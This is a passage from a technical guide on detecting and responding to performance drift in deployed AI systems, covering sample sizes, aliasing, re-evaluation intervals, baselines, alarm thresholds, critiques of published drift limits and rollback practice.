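Because of the cube root, extra grading speeds up the detection of slopes less than that of steps. Grading 400 conversations a week instead of 200 halves the weeks needed to detect a small step, but only shortens the window for this decline from 12 weeks to 10.

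**Sinusoid.** The average square of a wave with amplitude $A$ is $A^2/2$, half that of a constant shift of size $A$. Detecting it therefore takes twice as many readings:

$$n \ge 2\left(\frac{2.8\,s}{A}\right)^2$$

Detecting an oscillation with an amplitude of two points takes at least 18 readings (17.6 before rounding), even if the team knows both the period and where in the cycle each reading falls. Usually the team knows only the period, such as a day or a week. It can then fit a cosine and a sine and test both coefficients together with the F-test in *Optimization of experimental designs for biological rhythm discovery*. This takes 22 readings, or about 25 if the team also has to estimate the noise from those readings.

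The readings must also cover whole cycles. For an eight-week cycle, it would be sensible to wait 24 weeks, which is three cycles.

The table applies the formulas to changes of different sizes. The last column uses limits at three standard errors, as suggested in the second section for a dashboard of 20 metrics, which raises the factor from 2.8 to 3.84.

| Change in the assistant's pass rate | Weekly readings, 5% false alarms | Weekly readings, three-standard-error limits |
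|---|---|---|
| Step of 5 points | 2 | 3 |
| Step of 2 points | 9 | 17 |
| Decline of 0.5 points a week | 12 | 15 |
| Decline of 0.1 points a week | 35 | 44 |
| Swing of 5 points either side | 3 | 6 |
| Swing of 2 points either side | 18 | 34 |

The figures for the five-point swing are too small to use, because three weekly readings might show that the pass rate has moved but can't show that it is coming back. For a large swing, the necessary watching time depends on the length of the cycle rather than on the noise.

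### When the assumptions fail

#### An estimated baseline

Suppose the baseline is the average of ten weekly readings. Watching for longer afterwards doesn't reduce the error in that average. Two readings are still enough to detect a five-point step, but detecting a two-point step now takes 75 weeks instead of nine. With only eight baseline readings, no amount of later data would give an 80% chance of detecting the two-point step. A team that wants to detect small steps therefore needs to collect enough baseline readings early.

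#### Correlated readings

If bad weeks tend to follow bad weeks, each reading adds less information. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, studied this problem in atmospheric data. If the correlation between successive readings is $\phi$, the window for a slope grows by a factor of about

$$\left(\frac{1+\phi}{1-\phi}\right)^{1/3}$$

A correlation of 0.5 makes the window 44% longer, so the assistant's 12 weeks become about 17. The window for a small step, such as two points, grows more, from nine weeks to about 26, because its formula has no cube root.

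Correlation and an estimated baseline can together greatly increase the number of readings needed. *Power Computations for Intervention Analysis* (2016) gives an example with a correlation of 0.5, a step of 1.5 standard deviations and a 90% chance of detection. The analyst needs 10 further readings if the old level is known, but 23 if it must be estimated from the readings before the step.

Teams seldom know the correlation accurately when they plan their monitoring. Weatherhead and colleagues' formula gives a detection time of 13.6 years for a trend of 0.3% a year in an ozone record from Tateno, Japan. If the correlation were estimated from only two years of monthly data, the detection time could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 20 years.

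#### A known jump in the middle

Weatherhead and colleagues also found that a sudden shift in level, for example from a new instrument, can increase the time needed to detect a trend by 50% or more. If the support team replaced its LLM judge halfway through a decline and had no old outputs to rescore, it would have to estimate both the judge's effect and the slope from the same readings. Detecting the decline would then take 19 weeks instead of 12.

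#### More than one look

The two-week figure for a five-point step applies to a team that plans a test for two weeks after a release. A team that doesn't know when a step might occur has to keep testing, for example with the CUSUM from the second section, which takes about four weeks to detect the same step.

Cheaper evaluation can lengthen the wait further. Li tested a monitor that controls false alarms however often the team checks it, using a hard-to-detect simulated change. When the more expensive evaluator scored every item, the median delay was 327 items and the monitor missed the change in 2% of runs. Sending a fixed 20% of items to that evaluator cut the total cost to a third, but the monitor then missed the change in half of the runs. None of the settings produced a false alarm.

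### Fewer readings, further apart

A team can save money by measuring a slow decline less often, but it will detect the decline later. Gerrodette illustrates this with aerial counts of California sea otters. If the population grows by 5% a year, surveying every three years instead of every year halves the number of surveys needed, but detection takes nine years instead of seven. By then the population has grown by 55% instead of 41%.

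Five readings taken four weeks apart would be as good as 12 weekly ones for detecting the assistant's decline of half a point a week. But the five readings would span 16 weeks instead of 11, and the pass rate would have fallen by eight points instead of five and a half by the last reading.

### How the timing of readings can create or hide a cycle

Widely spaced readings have another cost, which is that a fast cycle can look like a slow one. This is called aliasing.

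Suppose the assistant's performance on a fixed test set follows a 24-hour cycle, and the team runs the set every 25 hours. Each run takes place an hour later in the day than the last. After 24 runs, the clock time is back where it started, and the readings have traced one complete cycle over 25 days:

$$\frac{1}{24} - \frac{1}{25} = \frac{1}{600}\ \text{cycles per hour}$$

One cycle per 600 hours is one every 25 days, so a team looking for the cause might search for something that happens monthly, although nothing in the system changes on that timescale.

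Testing at the same hour each day hides a daily cycle. If the score swings five points either side of 90% and the team always tests at the best hour, every reading is near 95%, so the chart is flat and the baseline is five points too high. If an engineer later moves the test to the worst hour, the readings drop by ten points, which looks like a step change in the system.

*Understanding the Lomb-Scargle Periodogram* (2017), a guide to finding cycles in astronomical data, explains that a team taking readings at a fixed interval $T$ can't distinguish between frequencies that differ by a multiple of $1/T$. Monitoring for longer at the same interval doesn't solve this problem. To identify a cycle reliably, the team needs more than two evenly spaced readings per cycle, and the data must contain no faster cycles.

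Irregular timing helps because no false cycle then fits all the readings exactly. The guide describes telescope observations taken seven days apart on average that still revealed a period of 2.58 hours. According to *Irregular time series in astronomy and the use of the Lomb-Scargle periodogram* (2013), random timing adds some noise, but this quickly becomes negligible as the number of readings grows.

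Tests need to run at varying times of day as well as on irregular dates. Ground-based telescopes work only at night, so even irregular observations from them show strong daily patterns caused by the schedule. A test that runs on random dates but always at 2 a.m. has the same weakness.

These schedules avoid both problems:

| What the team wants to detect | When to take readings |
|---|---|
| Daily cycle, large budget | Every three hours for at least two weeks |
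| Daily cycle, one run a day | Divide the day into eight three-hour slots and use each slot once every eight days, in a new random order each time |
| Weekly cycle | Every day at a random hour, for at least four weeks |
| Cycle in live conversations | Sample at random from the whole week and record the time of each conversation |

Tschisgale and Wulff used the three-hour schedule in their GPT-4o study, which avoids aliasing of a simple daily cycle. The one-run schedule is much cheaper. With the 1.6-point noise of a fixed set of 200 questions, two eight-day rounds would be enough to detect a daily swing of two points either side of the average.

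The random order matters because if the team moved through the slots in sequence, it would test every 27 hours, and a daily cycle would look like a nine-day one.

If the team records when each live conversation took place, it can group the graded conversations by hour of day and look for a daily swing without grading any more.

### How often to re-evaluate

The detection windows give the number of readings a team needs, but not how often each evaluation is worth paying for. Zhang and Esposito derive an answer by balancing the cost of evaluating against the cost of acting on old information. Their model has three inputs:

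- $c$ is the cost of one batch of evaluations.
- $q$ is the drift variance, meaning the variance of the system's unexplained movement in one week.
- $\kappa$ is the loss weight, the weekly cost of each unit of variance in the team's estimate of the system's level.

Just after a batch, the estimate has some remaining variance, $P_0$. Each week without a new batch adds $q$, so the variance after $u$ weeks is $P_0 + qu$. If the team evaluates every $h$ weeks, the average over the interval is $P_0 + qh/2$, and the total weekly cost is

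$$\frac{c}{h} + \kappa\left(P_0 + \frac{qh}{2}\right)$$

A longer interval reduces the first term and raises the second. If $P_0$ doesn't depend on $h$, the cost is lowest where the derivative is zero:

$$-\frac{c}{h^2} + \frac{\kappa q}{2} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad h = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\kappa q}}$$

Suppose the support team pays $2 to grade each conversation, so a batch of 200 costs $400. The assistant's level typically moves by one point a week, which makes $q$ equal to 1, and each squared point of uncertainty costs the company $50 a week. The best interval is then $\sqrt{800/50}$, or four weeks. If the level typically moved by two points a week, $q$ would be 4 and the best interval would be two weeks.

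The shortcut works only if the sampling variance is small compared with the drift between batches. The assistant doesn't meet this condition, because its sampling variance is 4.5 squared points and four weeks of drift add only 4. Zhang and Esposito's full cost formula, which lets $P_0$ vary with the interval, gives an interval of 3.3 weeks. But evaluating every four weeks costs only about 1% more, so the team doesn't need to get the interval exactly right.

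Estimating $\kappa$ is the hard part. The model also assumes that the team can act on the evaluation results. If repairs follow a fixed schedule regardless, extra evaluations don't reduce the losses from an unreliable system.

#### The five-week horizon

Zhang and Esposito didn't know the cost of a batch or the loss weight for the interview agent, so they didn't calculate its best interval. They calculated how long an evaluation stays informative. If $D$ is the size of a change the firm cares about, the uncertainty reaches that size after

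$$u = \frac{D^2 - P}{q}$$

weeks, where $P$ is the variance of the estimate at the last batch. They set $D$ to 0.20 standard deviations, the change in the agent's index around the April release. The estimated weekly movement outside releases was 0.086, so $q$ is 0.0074. The published forecasts imply that $P$ is about 0.003, and the result is about five weeks. By then, the model gives roughly a one-in-three chance that the agent has moved by at least as much as it did in April.

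The 95% interval for the rate of movement gives a range of 1 to 21 weeks, which is too wide to choose between weekly and quarterly evaluation.

The range is also based on the assumption that the agent's index moves a little every week, but it moved mainly in a few steps. By a rough calculation, the unexplained step of 0.34 in late May, spread over the roughly 15 weeks that the estimate covers, has a variance of $0.34^2/15 = 0.0077$ a week. That is a typical weekly movement of 0.088, almost exactly the published figure. The five-week figure therefore depends largely on that one step.

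If a system changes in rare jumps, its evaluation results stay accurate until the next jump and then become wrong all at once. Seeing one jump in five months gives little basis for predicting when the next will come.

The horizon is more meaningful for the agent's critical-failure rate, which changed more gradually. The forecast uncertainty for this rate was 1.9 percentage points after four weeks and 2.9 after twelve, while the rate varied by only about four points over the whole study.

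The square-root rule for drift also applies to steps, with different inputs. Suppose unexpected steps occur at an average rate of $r$ a week, and each costs $L$ a week until the next evaluation finds it. A step then goes unnoticed for $h/2$ weeks on average, so the weekly cost is $c/h + rLh/2$ and the best interval is $\sqrt{2c/(rL)}$. If the support team expects one such step every 20 weeks, at $1,000 a week, the best interval is again four weeks.

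This calculation doesn't need to include planned changes, because the team knows their dates. Zhang and Esposito suggest running an evaluation after every release and using the formula only for movement that the change log doesn't explain.

### Running short and long windows in parallel

Averaging more weeks lets a team detect smaller shifts. At the assistant's noise level, a team has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 5.9 points from one reading, 3.0 points from a four-week average and 1.7 points from a 12-week average.

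A long window responds slowly, though, because most of its readings predate the change. After a five-point step, a 12-week average falls by about 0.4 points a week and typically crosses its 5% limit in the third week. After a repair, the bad readings take 12 weeks to leave the average. A long window can also hide a cycle, because an eight-week average of an eight-week swing is flat whatever the amplitude.

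For a slow decline, the gap between the periods being compared matters as much as their length. *Overlapping window tests for correlation and trend* (2026) notes that a trend produces larger shifts between periods that are further apart. If the assistant declines by half a point a week, its latest four-week average is two points below the previous one, but six points below the one from 12 weeks earlier. Both differences have a standard error of 1.5 points, so the two-point drop could easily be chance, while the six-point drop is four standard errors from zero.

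A team can run both kinds of window at once, as a retailer in the next section does with 7-day and 30-day windows. Running each test at 2.5% keeps the combined false-alarm rate within 5%. This raises the factor from 2.8 to about 3.1, which lengthens the detection window by about 21% for a step and about 7% for a slope.

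## Which baseline and which alarm threshold suit each shape?

A monitor needs a baseline and an alarm threshold as well as enough readings, and the right baseline and threshold depend on the shape of the drift. After a step change, the team may need to move the baseline. For a trend, it should keep the baseline from launch. For an oscillation, it needs a seasonal baseline, with a separate level for each hour, weekday or time of year.

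### Resetting the baseline after a step

Suppose the support assistant's drop to 85% in week 7 came from the rule that it must hand more cases to human staff, and the company wants to keep the rule. If the baseline stays at 90%, the CUSUM total grows by about four points a week and its alarm never clears. If a fault then cuts the pass rate to 82%, the team gets no new alarm. Re-baselining, which means deliberately replacing the baseline, lets the chart detect the next change.

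The same applies to improvements. If a repair lifts the pass rate to 93% and the baseline stays at 90%, the assistant can lose the whole gain without triggering an alarm.

Re-baselining is right when the team understands the step, has judged the new level acceptable and has shown that it is stable.

The team understands the step once it knows what changed and when, and has evidence consistent with that explanation. Here, the extra failures should be conversations that the assistant handed over under the new rule. Without such evidence, the team could be accepting a fault as normal.

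The people responsible for the product have to decide whether 85% is acceptable, because a statistical test can show that the level is steady but not that it is good enough.

Showing that the level is stable takes time. If 85% is the low point of an eight-week swing, the new baseline will soon be too low. If it is part of a decline of half a point a week, the team needs about 14 readings for an 80% chance of detecting the slope, slightly more than the 12 in the previous section because readings near 85% are noisier. Until the team has shown that the level is stable, it can chart 85% as a provisional level and keep using the old baseline.

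The team should leave out the reading that triggered the alarm, because unusually low readings are the most likely to trigger alarms. Suppose the true rate has fallen to 87%. The Shewhart chart's lower limit is 83.6%, so any reading that triggers the alarm is at least 3.4 points too low.

A reset should also move the baseline only by the size of the step. Suppose the assistant had already slipped from 90% to 88% when the new rule cut the rate by another five points, to 83%. The baseline should then move from 90% to 85%. Setting it at 83% would also build in the earlier two-point loss, which nobody has explained or accepted.

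#### Automatic and forced resets

Some software resets its own baselines. *Qualixar OS* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a platform that runs teams of agents and uses several LLM judges to score their work. If at least half of the judges drift at the same time, the platform rebuilds their reference distributions from a held-out evaluation set. But the judges score live outputs, so when many of them shift together, the outputs may have changed instead. Resetting the baselines then could hide a real fault.

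A change of model can force a reset. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose rules for agents at financial institutions. When a provider releases a new version of the underlying model, the institution suspends the agent, discards its baseline and builds another from a new round of validation. The new baseline has to meet four conditions:

- The test prompts cover the agent's documented tasks, including edge cases and known attacks.
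- The results don't vary more than a set limit.
- There are at least 500 examples for the highest-risk agents, 200 for the middle tier and 50 for the lowest.
- People have reviewed at least 10% of the examples and found the reasoning acceptable.

These are sensible checks on the quality of a baseline, but they don't show whether the new version is worse than the old one, because the new baseline describes only the new version. The institution has to run both versions on the same tests to find that out.

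#### What to record

A baseline holds only for the conditions in which the team measured it. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, make this explicit for reliability certificates. Each certificate covers a particular mix of tasks, set of model versions and arrangement of agents, and makes no claim about any other. For a baseline, the team should record:

- the old and new levels, the normal spread, the number of readings and the dates they cover
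- the cause of the step, the evidence for it and the estimated size of its effect
- who accepted the new level, and why
- the versions of the model, prompt, tools, judge and rubric
- the mix of conversation types
- the total distance from the launch baseline, including all earlier resets

The team should also save outputs from before the reset so it can rescore them later. The total change since launch matters because a series of acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable loss.

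### Why a trend needs the launch baseline

Suppose the assistant's pass rate falls by a quarter of a percentage point a week, and the team resets the baseline to the current level every 13 weeks. An alarm goes off if the pass rate falls five points below the baseline. The gap never exceeds 3.25 points, so the alarm never goes off. After a year, the pass rate is 77%, 13 points below launch.

A rolling baseline does the same thing continuously. If the centres of the recent and reference windows are $g$ days apart, a steady decline of $r$ points a day produces a constant gap of $rg$. An alarm with limit $L$ therefore never responds, apart from noise, to a decline slower than

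$$r = \frac{L}{g}$$

Waiting longer doesn't help, because the reference level keeps falling at the same rate as the system.

#### MOSS at Target

Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, describe a service that has monitored product recommendations, search results and offers at the US retailer Target for more than six months. To check recommendations, the service samples products every four hours, and an LLM judge scores each recommended item from 1 to 10 for how well it fits.

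Two drift checks then compare the average score and the share of low scores (3 or less) with recent history. They run separately for each recommendation strategy, such as related items or products that people buy together.

| Check | Comparison | Warning | Critical alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | Current run with the past 7 days | Average down 1.5 points, or low scores up 15 percentage points | 2.5 points, or 25 percentage points |
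| Gradual | Past 7 days with the past 30 days | Average down 1.0 point, or low scores up 10 percentage points | 2.0 points, or 20 percentage points |

The seven-day window contains about 42 runs, which smooths out odd results. Neither check raises an alarm until the history is at least three days old, and the gradual check starts after about a week, once the longer window contains data that the shorter one doesn't.

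The centre of a 7-day window is 3.5 days back, and the centre of a 30-day window is 15 days back, so they are 11.5 days apart. The slowest steady decline that can trigger the one-point warning is therefore

$$\frac{1.0}{11.5} = 0.087 \text{ points a day}$$

If the average score falls by 0.05 points a day, the gap between the windows is always 0.58 points. Over 60 days, the score would fall by three points, for example from 5.5 to 2.5, without a warning from this comparison. The abrupt check would also miss the decline, because the current run would be only about 0.2 points below the 7-day average.

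The ten-point warning on the share of low scores can also miss a steady rise. At 0.8 percentage points a day, the share would rise from 28% to 76% in 60 days without triggering the warning.

The gradual check is even weaker during the first month, because the longer window isn't yet full. On day 14, the windows' centres are only 3.5 days apart, so the decline would have to be 0.29 points a day to trigger it.

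Small steps can also go undetected. A week after a step, the 7-day window contains only new data, but 7/30 of the 30-day window is new too. The gap between them therefore peaks at 77% of the step, so a step of less than 1.3 points triggers neither check. After 30 days, both windows contain only new data and the gap has closed.

#### Closing the gap

The remedy is a third comparison, between the past seven days and a fixed launch baseline. If the baseline is the average of the first seven days and the decline is $r$ points a day, the gap on day $t$ is $r(t-7)$, which keeps growing. A decline of 0.05 points a day reaches the one-point limit on day 27, and a decline of 0.01 points a day reaches it on day 107.

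Leaving the latest 7 days out of the 30-day window would help less. The centres would be 15 days apart, so declines slower than 0.067 points a day would still go undetected.

Nesen and colleagues intend the drift checks to complement regular rescoring of a fixed calibration set. Rescoring would reveal a change in the judge, but not a slow decline in the recommendations.

Even a fixed baseline can't reveal a fault that was already present when the team recorded the baseline. In one of Target's live placements, 41.6% of recommendations scored 3 or less because the software was filling empty slots with unsuitable products, compared with 9.8% under a newer set of algorithms. If that defect predated the monitoring, it would have looked normal against any baseline built from the placement's history. A team also needs an absolute minimum that doesn't depend on history, such as the 85% pass rate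 that the support team might have required before launch.

The same fix raised the average score from 4.68 to 6.93 in an offline test. MOSS also sends an alert when a run's average rises by 2.0 points, on the grounds that a sudden rise is more likely to come from a data problem than from a real improvement. If this placement supplied all the scores for its strategy, releasing the fix would trigger that alert, which is another reason to connect planned changes to the monitor.

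#### How well chosen are the limits?

Nesen and colleagues describe the limits as initial heuristics that operators chose, and say they haven't yet measured detection delay or false alerts. Their paper doesn't describe any change that the drift checks caught. Alerts about low-scoring recommendations revealed the two defects it reports.

The published figures suggest that the limits suit some strategies better than others. Recommendations for the same product tend to fail together, which makes the results noisier. In the test of the bundle fix, the confidence interval for the live placement was about twice as wide as it would have been if the scores were independent.

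In one typical run, MOSS scored 1,065 pairs of related items but only 247 pairs of bundled products. If the doubling applies to both, a 15-point rise in low scores is about five standard errors for related items but only 2.3 for bundles. With six runs a day, a 15-point limit would produce roughly one false warning every two weeks for bundles and almost none for related items. Setting a separate limit for each strategy would fix this.

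### A baseline for a cycle

In the earlier example of harder weekend questions, the assistant passes 90% of conversations on weekdays and 85% at weekends. If the team compares every day with the overall average of 88.6%, an ordinary Saturday looks bad and a Tuesday at 85% looks no worse than a Saturday. With separate weekday and weekend baselines, the Tuesday shows up as a five-point fall.

AWS advises teams to capture seasonal trends and peak and off-peak periods in the baseline data. AWS also suggests building a baseline from training data. This is riskier because a model usually does better on data it has already seen, as the Perth admissions model did with its bed predictions.

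Each extra slot in a seasonal baseline needs its own data. The team grades 200 conversations a week, or about 29 a day. It would need about 32 weeks to get the standard error of each weekday's baseline down to one point. With only two slots, it would need about six weeks for the weekday baseline and 22 for the weekend baseline. It can shorten the weekend wait by grading more weekend conversations.

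There are 168 hours in a week, so separate hourly baselines would be hopeless at this sample size. If performance rises and falls smoothly over the day, the team can fit a curve instead:

$$b(h) = m + a\cos\frac{2\pi h}{24} + c\sin\frac{2\pi h}{24}$$

Here $h$ is the hour, $m$ is the average level, and $a$ and $c$ determine the size and timing of the swing. This needs three estimates instead of 24, but it will miss a sharp dip at lunchtime.

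Collecting a yearly baseline takes at least a year, and confirming that the pattern repeats takes another. Until then, the team can limit the effect of seasonal questions by reweighting the pass rate to match the mix of conversation types at launch, or by using a fixed test set.

The seasonal baseline should stay fixed. Many dashboards compare today with the same day last week. This removes a weekly cycle, but the baseline is still rolling, so the comparison misses slow declines just as MOSS does.

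A seasonal baseline also describes what is usual, which may not be acceptable. If only 70% of the assistant's conversations pass every Sunday night, the monitor will treat that rate as normal. The absolute minimum should therefore apply at every hour.

### Matching the alarm to the shape

The table suggests alarms for each shape. The examples assume the assistant's usual noise of 2.1 points and independent weekly readings.

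| Shape | Reference level | What triggers the alarm | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | Launch baseline | Distance from launch | Four-week average 3 points below launch |
| Step | Recent weeks | Size of the jump | Two-week average 5 points below the previous eight weeks |
| Cycle | Seasonal baseline | Change in the size of the swing | Swing 2 points larger than usual over 24 weeks |

Each limit in the examples is about three standard errors of the quantity it applies to. A narrower limit would mostly add false alarms, but a team that can tolerate a three-point loss may prefer a wider one.

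An alarm on a metric's level works badly when the metric oscillates. If the pass rate swings five points either side of 90% every eight weeks, it spends about 1.6 weeks of each cycle below 86%. An alarm at 86% would go off in most cycles and then clear, and the team would soon learn to ignore it. If the swing is harmless, the team needs to know only when the swing grows.

An amplitude limit has to allow for noise, because an estimated amplitude can't be negative and noise alone makes it positive. With 24 weekly readings, a known period and no cycle, the estimate averages about 0.8 points and exceeds 1.5 points in 5% of cases, so a limit below 1.5 points would raise false alarms more than 5% of the time.

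#### Requiring an alarm to persist

A persistence rule, which requires several bad readings in a row before raising an alarm, allows a tighter limit without more false alarms. If nothing has changed, a single reading more than three standard errors below the baseline occurs about once in 740 weeks, while two in a row more than two standard errors below occur about once in 1,980 weeks. If the pass rate falls by two standard errors, or 4.2 points, each rule takes about six weeks on average to trigger.

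The advantage shrinks if successive readings are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, two readings in a row are about eight times as likely to both fall below the two-standard-error limit by chance as they would be if they were independent. Persistence rules also miss short cycles. A rule that requires three bad weeks in a row would rarely respond to a trough that lasts 1.6 weeks, however often the trough returns.

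Narayanan and Nagaraj base their alarms on both the size and persistence of drift. When an agent's drift exceeds the limit, a person reviews a sample of its recent reasoning while the agent keeps working. If the drift exceeds 1.5 times the limit, or the agent stays flagged for review too long, the institution takes the agent out of service. They reason that a review uses few resources and is reversible, so most false alarms can be handled at that stage.

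#### Separate limits for raising and clearing

If an alarm starts and stops at the same limit, noise can switch it on and off repeatedly. For example, if the limit and the assistant's true pass rate are both 86%, about half of the weekly readings fall on each side of the limit, so the alarm changes state about 26 times a year.

Now suppose the alarm starts below 86% but clears only above 89%. At a true rate of 86%, only about 11% of readings exceed 89%, and the alarm switches on or off about nine times a year. Requiring two good readings in a row before it clears would make it switch even less often. The clearing limit shouldn't be above the baseline, or the alarm could stay on after a full recovery.

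Clearing an alarm can also depend on evidence other than the metric. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's framework, an agent that has gone out of service must pass a full validation before it returns, even if its drift score has recovered.

### Testing published thresholds

Teams often copy a limit from a paper or another industry. They should first check how much damage the limit permits, how large the measure can get, and how much the measure varies when nothing has changed. Several published limits fail at least one of these checks.

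#### An entropy rate of 0.001 nats per step

Fadli (2025), in *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models*, uses a classifier to sort a model's replies into five kinds of behaviour. The monitoring algorithm then calculates their entropy:

$$S = -\sum_g p_g \ln p_g$$

Here $p_g$ is the share of replies of kind $g$. The entropy is zero if all replies are of one kind and 1.61 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) if the five kinds are equally common. The formula measures variety, so a model that always misbehaved in the same way would also score zero.

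Fadli calls a system stable if its entropy rises by less than 0.001 nats per step. This limits the rate of change but not the total. In Fadli's simulated tests, entropy averaged 0.12 nats in models with alignment training and 0.70 in less-aligned base models. A trained model whose entropy rose by just under 0.001 nats per step would count as stable, yet it would reach the base models' average in about 580 steps. The stricter limit for safety-critical systems, 0.0005, would only double that time.

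The limit is also too tight for the algorithm that applies it, which compares each reading of 50 replies with the one before. The entropy is 0 if all 50 replies are of the same kind, 0.098 nats if one is of a different kind, and 0.168 if two are. So a single reply can move the reading by 70 to 98 times the limit. If only two kinds of behaviour occurred, an unchanged model with a true entropy of 0.12 would trigger an alarm in about three-quarters of comparisons, and each alarm starts a retraining.

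The algorithm also lists a 0.2-nat limit on the level but never uses it. That limit would suit a trend much better. A model that started at 0.12 nats and gained 0.001 nats per step would reach it after 80 steps.

#### A Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.877

The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. *Qualixar OS* applies it to the scores each judge gives, and suspends a judge from voting if its scores are more than 0.877 from their original distribution:

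$$JSD(P \| Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(P \| M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(Q \| M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

$D_{KL}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. If $P$ and $Q$ have no values in common, $M$ is half of $P$ wherever $P$ occurs and half of $Q$ wherever $Q$ occurs. Every ratio is then 2, and the divergence from $M$ reaches its maximum, $\log 2$. This is 0.693 with natural logarithms, so an alarm limit of 0.877 could never be reached. With base-2 logarithms, the maximum is 1.

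Bhardwaj doesn't state the logarithm's base next to the formula, but takes the method from an earlier paper, *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026), which uses base 2. Even in base 2, the limit is extremely loose. If a judge that used to pass 90% of outputs starts failing every one, the divergence is only 0.76, so the judge keeps its vote. A fall in the pass rate from 90% to 85% gives 0.004.

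The origin of the number is unclear. *Qualixar OS* credits *Agent Behavioral Contracts* and a calibration on 18,000 agent sessions, but the earlier paper reports results from 1,980. The symbol $\Theta$ is the divergence limit in *Qualixar OS* but a reliability index in the earlier paper, where a high value is good. The two may have been confused.

The earlier paper's drift score combines the share of broken rules with the divergence between an agent's current and reference actions. Divergence counts for 40% under the default weights that Bhardwaj and colleagues give, so an agent that changed its actions completely but broke no rules would score at most 0.4. Any alarm limit above that would miss it.

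#### The 0.1 and 0.25 rule

The population stability index, or PSI, is a standard measure in financial model monitoring. It sorts two sets of data into bins and compares the share in each:

$$PSI = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

Here $e_i$ is the share of the baseline data in bin $i$, and $a_i$ is the share of the current data in that bin. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means the distribution is stable, 0.1 to 0.25 means a moderate change, and above 0.25 means a major one.

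The rule takes no account of sample size. If nothing has changed, the PSI averages roughly

$$(K-1)\left(\frac{1}{n_e}+\frac{1}{n_a}\right)$$

for $K$ bins and samples of $n_e$ and $n_a$. With ten bins and 200 items in each sample, that is 0.09, and about 35% of unchanged samples exceed 0.1. With 10,000 items in each sample, the average is 0.002, so a PSI of 0.05 is almost certainly a real change, yet the rule calls it stable.

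It also suits some metrics poorly. If the assistant's pass rate falls from 90% to 85%, the PSI for passes and failures is 0.023. The rate would have to fall to about 79% to count as a "moderate" change and 71% to count as a "major" one. These cut-offs may be reasonable for a rough check for shifts in a model's inputs, but the support team shouldn't use them for its pass rate.

#### Calibrating a limit with unchanged data

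Narayanan and Nagaraj avoid a universal threshold by measuring how far apart two samples are when nothing has changed. Their monitor converts an agent's written reasoning into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then measures the angle between the average embedding at validation and the average of the 100 most recent examples.

To set the limit, they repeatedly draw two random samples from the validation data and calculate the distance between them. The limit is the distance that only 5% of pairs exceed. The two samples must be the same sizes as those in the real comparison, which for high-risk agents uses 500 validation examples and 100 recent ones.

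A common shortcut is to split the 500 examples into two halves, which makes the limit too low. The variance of the difference between two averages is proportional to the sum of one over each sample size:

$$\frac{1}{250}+\frac{1}{250} = 0.008, \qquad \frac{1}{500}+\frac{1}{100} = 0.012$$

In their simulation, the shortcut flagged roughly 90% of unchanged high-risk agents instead of 5%. The error is this large because the simulated embeddings have 128 dimensions. Adding up that many small random differences gives nearly the same distance each time, so a 50% increase in variance pushes almost every agent over the limit. If the random variation were spread evenly over ten dimensions, a similar calculation would give a false-alarm rate of about 27%. Real embeddings may lie in between.

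With matched sample sizes, the monitor flagged all seven agents that had drifted and none of the ten that hadn't. This result is partly luck, since at the chosen error rates, about 45% of such runs would falsely flag at least one of the ten. The simulated drift was also large, at 3.3 to 8.3 times the limit, so the test doesn't show how well the monitor detects a slow decline.

The method assumes that when nothing has changed, recent examples vary in the same way as the validation data. Narayanan and Nagaraj note that real traffic may be correlated over time, which would make the limit too tight. Drawing whole days or weeks of data instead of single examples can allow for this. The support team could likewise use its baseline weeks to find how much its pass rate usually differs between two unchanged periods.

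## When should a system be repaired, rolled back or left alone?

Once the team has ruled out noise and a change in grading, a harmful step change usually calls for a rollback, and a trend needs a repair, which the team may have to repeat. A cycle is often best left alone unless the team can remove its cause. A serious safety failure justifies stopping the system before the team has made these checks or identified the shape of the drift.

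### After a harmful step, roll back and then diagnose

Suppose the support assistant handles 10,000 conversations a week, and a faulty release cuts its pass rate from 90% to 85%. Each week the release stays in service adds 500 failures. If engineers need two weeks to find the fault but only a day to restore the previous version, rolling back first avoids about 930 of the 1,000 extra failures.

The rollback also tests whether the release caused the drop. But the pass rate might have recovered anyway, so a better test is to serve both versions at the same time to randomly chosen customers. For an 80% chance of confirming a five-point difference, the team has to grade about 680 conversations from each version. Comparing the versions on a fixed test set usually takes fewer.

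If the release contained eight changes, the team can reverse four of them, see whether the problem disappears, and keep halving the set of possible causes. Three rounds are enough to find the cause if a single change is responsible. The method can fail when changes cause harm only in combination, as OpenAI believes happened with its sycophancy update.

Rollback can't reverse a change in what customers ask, and the old version may lack a security fix or quote an outdated refund policy. An agent may also have saved faulty notes that stay in its memory after the team restores the old version. The team therefore needs a saved copy of the whole configuration, including prompts, tools, data and settings, and should practise restoring it.

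#### When the vendor controls the model

A customer can't reverse a change that a vendor makes on its own servers, but it can prepare alternatives:

- Request a dated version of the model, and go back to an earlier one if the vendor still offers it.
- Keep a second model, preferably from another vendor, that has already passed the same tests.
- Send the affected types of conversation to human staff.
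- Rewrite the prompt, if the model still has the capability.
- Run an open-weight model instead.

The customer should record any workaround and retest it regularly. If the vendor later fixes the fault, a prompt written to compensate for it could cause a new step change.

#### Releasing the repaired version

A canary release gives a new version a small share of traffic before it reaches everyone. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) describes one for retrained models. The new model first serves 20% of cases, then all of them, while the old model makes predictions in the background for comparison during the second stage. The system rolls back if the new model does worse than the old one by a set margin, does worse than always guessing the most common answer, or receives data that looks corrupted.

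To stay in service, the new model also has to pass a test that counts only the cases where exactly one of the two models was right:

$$z = \frac{n_{\text{new}} - n_{\text{old}}}{\sqrt{n_{\text{new}} + n_{\text{old}}}}$$

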